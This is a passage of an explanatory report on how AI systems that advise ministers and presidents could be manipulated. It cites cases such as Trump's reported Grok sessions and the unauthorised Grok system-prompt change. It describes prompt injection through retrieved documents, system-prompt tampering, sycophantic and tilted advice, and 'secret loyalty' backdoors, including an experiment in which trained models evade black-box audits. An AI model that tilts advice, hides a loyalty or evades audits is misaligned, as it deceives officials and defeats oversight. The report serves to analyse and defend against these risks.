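# AI manipulation of the advice and information that political leaders rely on

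## What does it mean to manipulate an official's advice?

Ministers, presidents and legislators decide most questions by relying on what other people have read for them. Officials now also use AI systems, mostly chatbots that run on large language models, to summarise evidence, suggest options and predict what a policy will cost. Anyone who can distort those summaries can influence a public decision without holding office or meeting the person who makes it. A decision-maker is anyone with authority over such a decision. An AI adviser is any AI system that summarises, suggests or recommends for that person, whether or not it has an official role. Both are part of an advisory environment, which includes all the people, documents and systems through which facts and options reach the decision-maker.

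A hypothetical trade minister must decide by Friday whether to restrict grain exports. A restriction would keep bread cheap at home, at a cost to farmers and traders. The best estimate of that cost, meaning the figure a competent analyst would reach with every document and enough time, is 10 billion. The minister wants the restriction and hopes the cost is 4 billion. Nobody in the office can read the several hundred relevant documents by Friday, so a staff member has an AI system summarize them in a two-page brief.

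### From raw data to the minister's desk

The raw data are customs records, harvest forecasts, bank research notes, studies of earlier export bans, and letters from farmers and millers. They can be flawed before any software processes them. The harvest survey may be a year old, or a company with a stake in the outcome may have paid for one of the studies.

The next step is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents or the web and gives the model the passages that best match the question. The model uses these passages to write its answer. Suppose the documents contain twenty cost estimates that run from 3 to 16 billion and average 10 billion. If the search returns only the five lowest, at 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 billion, every figure in the brief will be genuine, but their average will be 4 billion.

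As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) explains, developers train a language model by having it predict the next word across a huge quantity of text; when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside it. Developers then train it further on answers that people have written and on people's choices between competing answers. An operator also gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The prompt may only call for short, polite answers, but it can just as easily specify which sources the model should prefer.

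A model can make up a figure, repeat the biases of its training text, or treat evidence as instructions. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. A line buried in a retrieved report ("treat the 4 billion estimate as authoritative") may therefore work as a command. Other errors are harder to predict. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, describes small tests in which a chatbot rated the same pro-nuclear argument 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a Zurich economics institute and 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation that campaigns against nuclear power. The chatbot called the foundation an implausible source for such a view. Many human readers would instead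 give the argument more credit for having persuaded an opponent.

The staff member's prompt is fourth in this list, but it starts the process, so its wording affects both what the system retrieves and what the model writes. "What would a restriction cost?" and "Help me show the minister that a restriction is affordable" lead to different searches. In another of its tests, AlgorithmWatch had a model reply to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician and one from the office of a centre-right one. Both asked for an evidence-based answer. The model told the first office that strong regulation was better supported and the second that caution was, claiming medium confidence each time. The emails also expressed opposite worries, so the test cannot separate the effect of the politician's name from that of the stated opinion. Similar changes in other runs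 sometimes had no such effect.

Last, the staff member edits the draft and may cut "Between 7 and 15 billion, most likely 10" to a single number because the page is full. The larger danger is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The minister then reads two pages and cannot tell what is missing.

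### Manipulation, persuasion and plain mistakes

Manipulation is influence that works by hiding, distorting or selecting information, or by exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving reasons the person could examine. In the manipulated grain brief, someone who wants the restriction has arranged for the system to favour low estimates. The brief gives 4 billion as the consensus and leaves out the fifteen higher figures, so the minister does not know they exist and cannot weigh them.

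An honest brief may push just as hard for the same policy, but it puts the cost at 10 billion, argues that a bread shortage would cost more, and sets out the best case against the policy. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, in which rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately avoids or weakens that scrutiny.

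In a case of ordinary error, the brief gives 4 billion because the model used the figure for wheat alone as the total for all grain. The mistake isn't designed to benefit anyone, and the figure in the next brief may be too high instead.

A biased brief gives a figure of 7 billion because most of the studies in the collection cover short, cheap export bans, and any minister who asked would get the same figure. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to want or believe. A sycophantic system gives this minister 5 billion and a colleague who opposes the restriction 15 billion, from the same documents. The effect of sycophancy on the decision is less obvious. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The advice favoured considerations on the user's side and used flattering language,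 but on average it moved people away from their initial leanings.

Tilt is a consistent lean in advice towards one conclusion that the evidence does not justify. Bias, sycophancy and manipulation can each produce it, and a reader could measure it whatever the cause.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main candidates. One is that manipulation is hidden influence, which fits the grain brief but misses nagging and guilt trips, since their targets know what is going on. Another is that manipulation bypasses reason. A strict reading of this excludes nearly everything except subliminal messages, while a loose reading counts even a vivid anti-smoking poster as manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds that people often believe testimony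 without consciously reasoning about it, which does not mean they have been manipulated. The definition above is closer to a third option, proposed by the philosopher Joel Rudinow in 1978, that manipulation is either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Joining two conditions this way is a little untidy, but it covers both the missing estimates and a staff member who frightens a tired minister with pictures of bread queues.

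A two-page brief on several hundred documents has to leave almost everything out, so omission cannot be manipulation in itself, but this does not excuse every omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges" (small changes in how someone presents a choice) with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into each other but are not entitled to shove a rival out of the door. A brief is manipulated, rather than merely short, when somebody chose the omissions to produce a conclusion. That somebody is usually a person, though it could be the AI system itself if training has given it aims of its own.

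El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice because many exchanges involve both. A brief might, for example, contain mostly sound arguments and one manipulative paragraph.

A manipulated brief can still lead to the right decision. If a bread shortage would cost 12 billion, the minister should restrict exports whether the restriction costs 4 billion or 10. Akbulut and colleagues would still count a process harm, because the brief undermined the minister's reasoning, but no outcome harm. The distinction matters legally because, as they point out, the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

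Some political manoeuvres influence a decision without manipulating the advice behind it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, separates tactics that work on a person's state of mind from tactics that change the situation. Getting the cabinet to vote before the harvest figures come out belongs to the second group, and even an excellent brief would not prevent it.

### A threat model for the grain brief

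Security engineers describe their concerns in a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, how an attack could happen and what effect it would have. NIST's glossary describes threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence. Writing a threat model turns a vague suspicion, such as "the AI might be compromised", into claims that somebody can check.

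The main thing to protect here is what NIST calls integrity, meaning that the system's output serves its intended purpose and not the attacker's. An attacker might instead want to make the brief arrive too late for Friday, or to read the minister's questions and use the answer to trade grain. Those are separate goals and matter less for this topic.

NIST lists four kinds of access an attacker may have: control of some of the training data, the ability to send queries to the model, control of documents that the system will fetch, and the ability to change the model's weights. A ministry should add a fifth, control of the system prompt, which whoever operates the tool has. Two attackers who want the same restriction can have very different access.

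| | A milling company | An employee of the firm that operates the tool |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | An honest cost estimate and a full list of options | The same |
| Motive | Pays less for grain when exports stop | Favours trade restrictions, or takes money from someone who does |
| Access | Can publish reports on the web; cannot touch the model | Can write the system prompt |
| Route | Low-cost studies, worded to match likely searches, enter through retrieval | A standing instruction to prefer "mainstream" estimates, with a list of approved sources |
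| Effect | 4 billion in this brief | Lower costs in every brief on trade restrictions until someone reads the prompt |

The motive row is blank for sycophancy and bias. A ministry that plans only for attackers will miss both, so it helps to fill in the other rows first and leave motive blank if no one had one.

### One bad decision or a lasting tilt

The milling company corrupts one decision. It has to know that the decision is coming, get its material in before Friday and lower the estimate sharply, from 10 billion to 4 billion. People may well notice an error that large once the real costs arrive, but by then the ships will have stayed in port.

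The employee could also make a smaller change. Suppose the ministry's cost estimates are typically off by 20 per cent (one standard deviation), as often too high as too low, and the altered tool also takes 10 per cent off the cost of every trade restriction. The grain brief now gives 9 billion, which is only half a standard deviation from the truth and would not arouse suspicion. Over 400 briefs, though, independent errors mostly cancel, and their average should lie within about 1 per cent of zero (20 divided by the square root of 400). A bias of 10 per cent would therefore be obvious to anyone who had kept all 400 briefs and later learned the true costs.

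A tilt that small changes only close decisions. If one decision in twenty would have gone narrowly against a restriction, the tilt reverses 20 of the 400 decisions, all in the same direction. Ordinary error would also have reversed some, but in both directions. This is why a lasting tilt can matter more than a dramatic fraud, and why some researchers connect it with gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI systems take over the work that gave people that influence.

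*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model of an AI adviser to study whose decisions a tilt would affect most. In the model, distortion does the most damage when a person's political preferences and prior beliefs diverge, and less when they coincide. The grain minister is therefore more vulnerable if she wants the restriction but privately suspects that it is expensive. This result is theoretical and its assumptions may not describe a real ministry, but it contradicts the common idea that people who already believe what they want to believe are the easiest to mislead.

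### Why a minister is a different target from an electorate

Most writing about AI and political manipulation concerns voters, where the harm comes from volume. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes harms that appear only in aggregate. For example, one AI-written comment to a public agency is harmless, but a million can distort the agency's view of what the public wants. Because each voter has only one vote, anyone who wants to sway an electorate has to reach a great many people, and a campaign that large is hard to hide.

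One person makes the grain decision, and perhaps five people handle the brief. That is few enough for an attacker to study individually, and a single success moves billions.

Staff can make manipulation harder or easier. An experienced trade official would question the 4 billion figure and call someone to check it. But an attacker can also influence the minister indirectly, by misleading the staff member who writes the prompt. If staff all put similar questions to the same tool, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. AlgorithmWatch warns that apparent consensus among officials may come from chatbots giving them similar answers, and that those answers may reach ministers without anyone examining the trade-offs.

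Experiments on the public may therefore be a poor guide to how officials would respond. Akbulut and colleagues tested 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms. These people had no advisers to consult, and their careers did not depend on their answers.

A voter's leaflet can end up in a newspaper, but a minister's brief usually stays secret, so outside experts don't get the chance to object that the figure should be 10. Even basic facts about how ministers use chatbots are hard to get. AlgorithmWatch recounts that the British government released seven ChatGPT questions from its technology secretary and then rejected wider requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital ministry replied that its minister had not used chatbots in his official function, though he had told a newspaper that he often spent an hour or two a day structuring his thoughts with one. Secrecy also gives the minister some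 protection, because the milling company cannot see the staff member's prompt and has to guess which documents the search will fetch.

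## How much do officials already rely on AI?

Prompts and briefs usually stay secret, so most evidence of officials' AI use comes out by choice or by accident, as when a prime minister mentions it in an interview or a stranger on a train photographs an aide's phone. A leader's own statement is good evidence of some use, though leaders choose what to mention. A released record, such as a list of prompts, is better evidence, but officials decide what counts as a record. When an unnamed source describes a conversation, readers have to trust the journalist who spoke to that source. The weakest evidence is an outsider's inference from a finished policy that a chatbot might have suggested it.

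Who uses the tool also matters. A leader who uses a chatbot alone may have nobody to catch a bad answer. When staff use AI, its output reaches the leader in briefs and drafts, often without a label. A flaw in a tool supplied by an institution could affect thousands of officials at once.

| Case | Who used AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ulf Kristersson, prime minister of Sweden | The leader | His own statement |
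| Lee Jae-myung, president of South Korea | The leader | His own public post |
| Karsten Wildberger, German digital minister | The minister | His own statement, which sits badly with his ministry's reply |
| Peter Kyle, former UK technology secretary | The minister | Released record of seven prompts |
| Liz Kendall and Kanishka Narayan, UK ministers | Neither, for ministerial business | Official reply to an information request |
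| Donald Trump, US president | The leader | His own statement that he uses AI; an unnamed official for what he asked Grok |
| Aide to Andy Burnham, UK prime minister | Staff | Photographs and a spokesperson's statement |
| US Senate | Institution (permission only) | Official memo, through press reports |
| Redbox, UK government | Institution | Usage figures |
| US tariff formula of April 2025 | Unknown | Inference |

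### Leaders and ministers who consult chatbots themselves

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, if only for a "second opinion". Euronews reports that he asks them what others have done and whether his government should be thinking the exact opposite. The second question is sensible because it invites disagreement. His spokesman said that the prime minister gives these services no security-sensitive information and uses them only for general analysis and preliminary assessments. That addresses concerns about leaks better than concerns about influence, because a preliminary assessment can determine which questions he later puts to his human advisers. Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that a chatbot only paraphrases views from its training,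 and that relying on it for simple things leads to overconfidence.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, cited Google's Gemini in October 2026 after critics said that inviting officials from two investigative bodies to a Cabinet meeting could undermine those bodies' independence. Lee replied on X that he had checked with the chatbot, and the post caused an outcry, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. Before taking office, he had said that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis. The post suggests that he used Gemini to defend the invitation rather than to decide whether to send it.

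A Korean reporter asked the AI researcher Joanna Bryson whether displaying a chatbot's answer to win an argument differs in principle from using a chatbot for research. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) replied that leaders should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. She added that the sources a chatbot lists may not be the ones that produced its answer. Readers can still check whether those sources support the claim.

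Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has described his use of AI in unusual detail, although his ministry reported no official use. He told Die Zeit that he gives Anthropic's chatbot Claude some unstructured thoughts, asks it to organise them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the result and then repeats the process, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch finds it hard to see how this could fall outside his job. The ministry may have counted only use on official accounts or for official documents, in which case both statements could be true. The research ministry gave a similar reply about its own minister, Dorothee Bär. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he tried an AI tool, which he did not name, on a pension bill and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording".

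In Britain, New Scientist magazine obtained the seven ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. These are modest questions, but the answer to the last could affect policy, since a minister who blames high costs will favour different measures from one who blames a lack of skills.

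Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used no chatbots for ministerial business after their appointments in September 2025, according to a reply to an April 2026 freedom-of-information request reported by Tech.eu. Both use them privately. The Telegraph had earlier reported that Narayan's private use includes "core research" and background information. He presumably remembers what he learns this way when he does ministerial work, so the official reply could be accurate and still leave out the influence that matters. A government spokesperson also said that "a range of AI tools" supports the work that the two ministers direct, so a minister may read AI-assisted work every day without ever opening a chatbot.

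### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

The most serious report concerns a military operation. TIME (2026) interviewed President Trump at the White House on 28 September and published Eric Cortellessa's article "What Trump Has Built" on 1 October. According to the article, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, came to the Oval Office in December 2025 for a "clandestine" meeting, and Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. At the time, Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he alleged were smuggling drugs. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the relevant paragraphs.

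Trump asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. US forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and people celebrated in the streets. Trump concluded that Grok was "ingenious".

TIME attributed Grok's answer to an unnamed official who was present, and Trump's admiration to unnamed "officials". The public therefore can't check exactly how Grok was asked, and a small difference in wording could matter ("how would Venezuelans react?" is a more open question than "they'd celebrate, wouldn't they?"). Trump himself has confirmed only that he uses AI. When a reporter on Air Force One asked what for, he replied, "I don't wanna tell you that" (The New Republic, *Trump Refuses to Say What Exactly He’s Using AI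 For*).

Even if every detail is right, the report does not show that Grok influenced the decision. Mediafax's Romanian account, *Trump a cerut ajutorul lui Grok înainte de operațiunea împotriva lui Maduro*, says that Trump reportedly asked about the public's reaction, not whether to order a capture, and that the administration was already preparing for what might follow Maduro's removal. Washington had also imposed a maritime blockade and designated Maduro's government a terrorist organisation, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026). Having already taken those steps, Trump may have wanted company more than advice. Some retellings go beyond the evidence. The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* refers to reporting that suggested the Grok sessions "inspired" the operation, but that claim does not appear in the paragraphs Goddard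 quotes.

It is also plausible that the chatbot's answer influenced Trump's decision. Fear of a hostile population is an obvious reason to hesitate before seizing a foreign leader, and a confident answer could have reduced that fear. The owner of the company that made the chatbot was also in the room. Without the transcript and some record of what Trump thought before he asked, neither account can be ruled out.

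Grok's apparent success is also weak evidence that it is a good adviser. The prediction that "many Venezuelans would celebrate" was easy to satisfy in a country of tens of millions with an unpopular ruler, and it left out harder questions, such as what the army would do and who would govern afterwards. If Trump did conclude that Grok was ingenious, he may trust its later answers more.

### The request for the chatbot records

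On 28 October 2026, six days before the midterm elections, two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about the TIME report. They asked whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties, and told him to preserve every prompt he and his staff had entered for official purposes, and the answers. Their request also covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

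The Democrats gave three reasons for concern, which Common Dreams' *Democrats Ask Trump* (2026) quotes. They said Trump had consulted Grok about the Venezuelan deployment but had not consulted Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war. They also said that unsecured use of chatbots by the president and his closest advisers put national security at risk and exposed the country to "malign influence from unknown and unaccountable third parties".

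They cited a US intelligence report that relied on a chatbot and misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, and allegations that overreliance on AI contributed to a US strike on an Iranian school. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that 123 children were killed there. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that neither episode shows that Grok was involved.

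Raskin and Garcia also asked for a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* gives the fullest list of topics, which are whether the White House keeps records of chats on commercial platforms outside its own systems, whether the companies can keep those chats or train models on them, and who else can see the prompts, answers and logs. According to IBTimes UK, they also asked for a description of Trump's own use, including any in front of outsiders such as Musk. An investigation into whether someone had tampered with a president's AI advice would need much of the same information.

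The White House told Politico, which first obtained the letter, that it "preserves all required records in accordance with the law", according to The Daily Beast. This reply does not confirm or deny that the Grok session took place, and its meaning depends on which records the law requires the White House to keep. Raskin and Garcia rely on the Presidential Records Act, a 1978 law that made a president's official records public property. In April 2026, however, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the act is unconstitutional. House Democrats' Litigation Task Force, which Raskin and Garcia help to lead, calls that opinion "fundamentally flawed", so the two were already fighting the administration over the act when they wrote their letter.

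On 20 May a federal court ordered the White House Office, the National Security Council and presidential advisers to comply in full with the act from 26 May, as DRG News (2026) reports. The administration appealed, and oral argument is scheduled for 16 October, according to a brief by 106 Members of Congress (2026). The Grok meeting took place five months before the order took effect. If Trump typed his questions on Musk's phone or into another private account, the White House may never have had a copy.

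When they wrote the letter, Raskin and Garcia belonged to the minority party and could not force an answer. Before the vote, UNN's *Congress members demand that Trump preserve correspondence with artificial intelligence* reported that the two were expected to chair the judiciary and oversight committees if their party won the House. The Democrats then won both chambers, which will give them new powers over hearings and subpoenas, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), but a subpoena can only produce records that someone kept.

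### Staff and the tools that institutions supply

Staff use is probably more common than leaders' use and gets less attention. Researchers call it "shadow use" when officials use generative AI without any formal framework or oversight. Staff use is rarely seen in public, but in November 2026 a fellow passenger photographed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, working on a speech with ChatGPT. The Cypriot newspaper Politis compiles the British reports in *Με prosecco και ChatGPT επεξεργαζόταν την ομιλία του Βρετανού πρωθυπουργού*. The aide wanted to make a passage on the decline of industry more emotional and gave ChatGPT two versions, and it picked the one that linked coal miners to their families and communities.

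Downing Street said that Burnham writes most of his speeches himself and that the aide had asked for feedback on a finished draft. The news agency PA reported that none of ChatGPT's suggestions ended up in the speech. The photographs and the official reply prove that a prime minister's aide used ChatGPT on a speech, but they don't show whether AI was used on policy. The case is still useful because it came out by chance, and the public would probably never have heard of it if the aide had sat facing the other way.

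In March 2026 the chief information officer of the US Senate's sergeant-at-arms permitted the use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot for official business, as Market Realist's *US Senate members can now use ChatGPT and other AI tools* reports, citing the New York Times. According to the memo, Copilot can help with drafting, summaries, research, talking points and "briefing material". A 2024 policy bars staff from using AI in decision-making. That limit is hard to maintain in practice, because a senator who votes based on an AI-written summary has used AI in a decision. The memo is good evidence that AI use is permitted, but it doesn't show how much senators and their staff use it.

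Britain had its own tool, Redbox, which could summarise documents and turn information into a Cabinet note. The consultancy Accenture helped build it on commercial language models. AlgorithmWatch reports that in summer 2025 Redbox had over 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week. That is about one message per user each working day, much lighter use than Wildberger's, though a few people may have used it heavily while thousands hardly used it.

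By October 2025 the British government was winding down Redbox, partly because many departments could now get Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. The Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT Enterprise for 2,500 civil servants. Redbox relied on outside companies for its models, but now outside companies supply the whole product. Switzerland's GovGPT runs on a model that Meta has released for others to use. The Swiss press has mentioned GovGPT repeatedly, but AlgorithmWatch did not find it on official government websites.

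Other parts of the US government also use Grok. FedScoop reports that the health department, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management all use it to some degree. According to Mediafax, Pentagon officials have said that US forces used a version called Gov Grok in the war with Iran to support deployments and target selection. If that is accurate, this use was closer to the use of force than anything in the Oval Office story, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on one person's memory of a conversation, as that story does.

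### Did a chatbot write the US tariff formula?

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that differed from country to country, and some very poor countries that buy little from the United States received high ones. Observers worked out that the formula was essentially the US trade deficit with a country divided by US imports from that country, then halved. A deficit of $60 billion on imports of $100 billion would give a tariff of 30 per cent. Several chatbots, when asked how to "solve" trade deficits, suggested much the same approach but warned that it was very simplistic and risky. Many observers concluded that someone in the administration had asked a chatbot and ignored the warnings.

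AlgorithmWatch, which retells the story, calls it "admittedly unprovable". The claim is plausible, but the match between the formulas is weak evidence for it. The formula uses two published trade figures and is simple enough that an official could easily have invented it. The chatbots and the officials could also have taken it from the same earlier writing about trade. Because people questioned the chatbots after the tariffs were announced, some chatbots may have searched the web and found news about them. Much stronger evidence would be an unusual mistake that appeared in both a chatbot's answer and the official calculation, a prompt dated before April, or a statement by somebody who took part.

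### How often, on what questions and with what effect

These cases can't establish how often officials consult AI, because they come from a handful of countries and nearly all involve someone who talked about it or got caught. Ministers who use a chatbot quietly don't appear in press reports, so actual use is probably higher than the public cases suggest. AlgorithmWatch thinks it likely that many officials and politicians work as Wildberger does, and cites a study by the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that found ministers using chatbots to organise their ideas, but it says it is not accusing leaders of handing over their thinking altogether. Official denials don't rule out use, because each ministry decides where private use ends. Questions in parliament have also revealed little. When the German party Die Linke asked about AI in the federal government, the reply of October 2025 mostly pointed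 to material that was already public.

Even less is public about what officials ask AI. Kyle's seven prompts are on record, but Trump's question about Maduro is one person's recollection, and the other examples are leaders' own descriptions of their habits. To test how chatbots respond to officials, AlgorithmWatch had to make up plausible prompts. According to FedScoop, the National Archives tells US federal agencies to keep AI results that they rely on in decisions, so those agencies should have better records, but they may not publish them.

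AI's effect on decisions is hardest to establish, because that requires knowing what the official would have done without it. The case of Burnham's aide is the closest to complete, with a question, an answer and a speech that reportedly went ahead without the suggestions. In the Venezuela case, a question and an answer were reported and a decision followed a few weeks later, but the public has no evidence connecting them beyond the order in which they happened.

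## Who could alter the AI model that advises an official?

Most officials who consult a chatbot use the same commercial products as the public. Sweden's prime minister and the aide who worked on Andy Burnham's speech both used ChatGPT, so anyone who changed how ChatGPT answers could have influenced them both without knowing that either used it. To make such a change, someone would have to alter the model, its standing instructions or the text it learns from, which takes more than publishing a misleading web page.

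| Who | Possible motive | Access | Officials affected | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's leadership | Lighter regulation, contracts, political aims | Everything, from training data to system prompt | Everyone who uses the model, in any country | Staff who carry out the change |
| An employee | Conviction, a grievance, a bribe | Whatever the job allows, often the system prompt | Everyone whose product runs on that prompt | Colleagues who review changes; users, if the change is crude |
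| A government that buys or regulates the model | Reliable advice, or advice that suits those in power | Contract terms and the threat of cancellation | Its own officials, and others if the supplier changes the model for everyone | Suppliers and campaigners, if the terms are public |
| An attacker who reaches the training data | Profit, espionage, sabotage | Text that the developer will collect | Everyone who uses the finished model | Whoever checks the data |

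### The Grok prompt changes of 2025

A system prompt is the easiest part of a model's set-up to change, because it is ordinary text and can be edited without retraining the model. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa. Wiggers (2025) reports in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* that Grok did this in reply to dozens of posts, including posts on unrelated subjects.

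xAI explained itself the next day. Somebody had altered Grok's system prompt early on Wednesday, and the new text directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company statement that IT-Online quotes. xAI called the change unauthorised and a violation of its policies. Whoever made it had got round the company's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

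Users therefore noticed within hours, and the company had an explanation in about a day. It helped that the replies were public and bizarre. When users asked Grok about its instructions, it said it had been told to accept the genocide narrative as real and to work it into its answers "even if the query is unrelated". *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that a model is not a reliable source on its own prompt. But if Grok's account was roughly right, users noticed the change because it affected answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would have reached far fewer people, and most of them would have had no reason to suspect it.

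xAI did not name the person or disclose how the change was made. Its account may be completely true, but outsiders have no means of telling a rogue employee from a manager whose instruction the company later disowned. Tighter review can stop the employee. It does much less about managers, who decide what the review requires.

An earlier episode is more like the grain brief. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored some of its sources, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change then too, according to Engadget. Missing sources are harder to notice than a lecture on South Africa under an unrelated post. In the days after the May change, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI did not clarify whether the same prompt change was responsible. So even after a company admits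 to a change, users may not know which answers it affected.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from editing them without review and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Publication is a real improvement, because anyone can read the prompt and object. It doesn't reveal changes made in training, however, and a government customer would still have to find out whether its own version runs on the published text. That question now has practical importance, because several US agencies, and reportedly the armed forces, use Grok.

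### Would a ministry have noticed as quickly?

When the employee in the grain example takes 10 per cent off the estimated cost of every trade restriction, the change will almost certainly go unnoticed, because the figure in the brief is still on topic and plausible, and only a handful of people see it.

The ministry could still catch the tilt by comparing its estimates with what restrictions actually cost. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 20 per cent, it would need about (2.8 × 20 ÷ 10)², or 32, briefs to detect a 10 per cent tilt. (The 2.8 comes from the usual statistical standards, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real tilt.) If the ministry commissions one such brief a week and learns the true cost a year later, it would have its answer after about 19 months, compared with a few hours for Grok. But it only learns the cost of restrictions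 it imposes, so if it imposes half of them, the wait is more than two years.

Somebody who read the system prompt could find the manipulation much faster, but only if they recognised it. They might take "Prefer mainstream estimates" for good practice unless they checked which sources the approved list leaves out.

### Company leaders and secret loyalties

The people who run an AI company don't need to evade its review process to alter its model. They can order changes to the training itself, which leave no instruction in the prompt for anyone to find. They also have a stake in many decisions that officials bring to a chatbot, such as how to regulate AI or which software to buy. Plenty of their influence is legitimate, because somebody has to decide how a model should handle contested political questions. Users can allow for a developer's rules when it publishes them, so the concern is influence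 that the company hides.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the extreme case, in which someone builds a secret loyalty into a model. This is a hidden disposition to serve the interests of someone other than the model's apparent user. Forethought compares such a model to a spy who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. It considers an executive at a leading AI company most likely to do this, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might also manage it.

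Forethought's main concern is a coup that relies on military AI, but it also suggests that secretly loyal systems could give their master's opponents misleading advice on technical and strategic questions. They could also covertly underperform for everyone except that master. For example, such an adviser might always give the trade minister accurate grain costs and distort its advice only when the ministry considered restricting exports of AI chips.

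This selectiveness makes a secret loyalty harder to detect than open bias. An openly biased model gives slanted answers to anyone who raises the subject, so a journalist can find the bias by asking similar questions and comparing the replies. A secretly loyal model behaves well until it meets particular circumstances, and a tester who doesn't know what they are may never create them. The loyalty is also stored in the model's weights, so a tester can't find it by reading, as they could a suspicious sentence in a prompt.

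In its April 2025 report, Forethought thought that building a secret loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult. The work would have taken a lot of skilled labour, so colleagues would probably have noticed, and the deceptive behaviour that researchers could then train into models was basic and easy to detect. Forethought expects this protection to weaken as AI systems take over the work of building AI, because an executive could then order the change without involving another person, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next. Detection methods will also improve, so much of the disagreement is about whether outside auditors will have tools as good as the developer's and whether the developer will let them examine the model and its training data.

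In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger tested part of this argument by building what they describe as the first models with a narrow secret loyalty (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*). They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. The models did this in about 70 per cent of conversations that met these conditions, at most 2.5 per cent of those where the user's views did not fit, and at most 1 per cent of those involving a different politician.

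Lamerton and Roger then acted as auditors who could question a model but not look inside it. All five questioning techniques failed when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and also when the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17 per cent. Checking the training data worked much better. A separate AI model, given samples of the training conversations, picked out planted ones even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the total, though its accuracy fell as they became rarer.

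The result is uncomfortable because an official who uses a finished product normally has the weaker kind of access. Still, the models were small and the researchers had complete control over the training, so the experiment does not show that anyone could hide a loyalty from a large company's own engineers. The behaviour was also far cruder than biased cost estimates. Someone checking the training data can easily recognise a conversation that encourages terrorism, but might see nothing wrong with one that gives low estimates.

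### Poisoned training data

An attacker outside the company can try to alter the model through data poisoning, which means planting material in its training data to change its later behaviour. Developers collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish.

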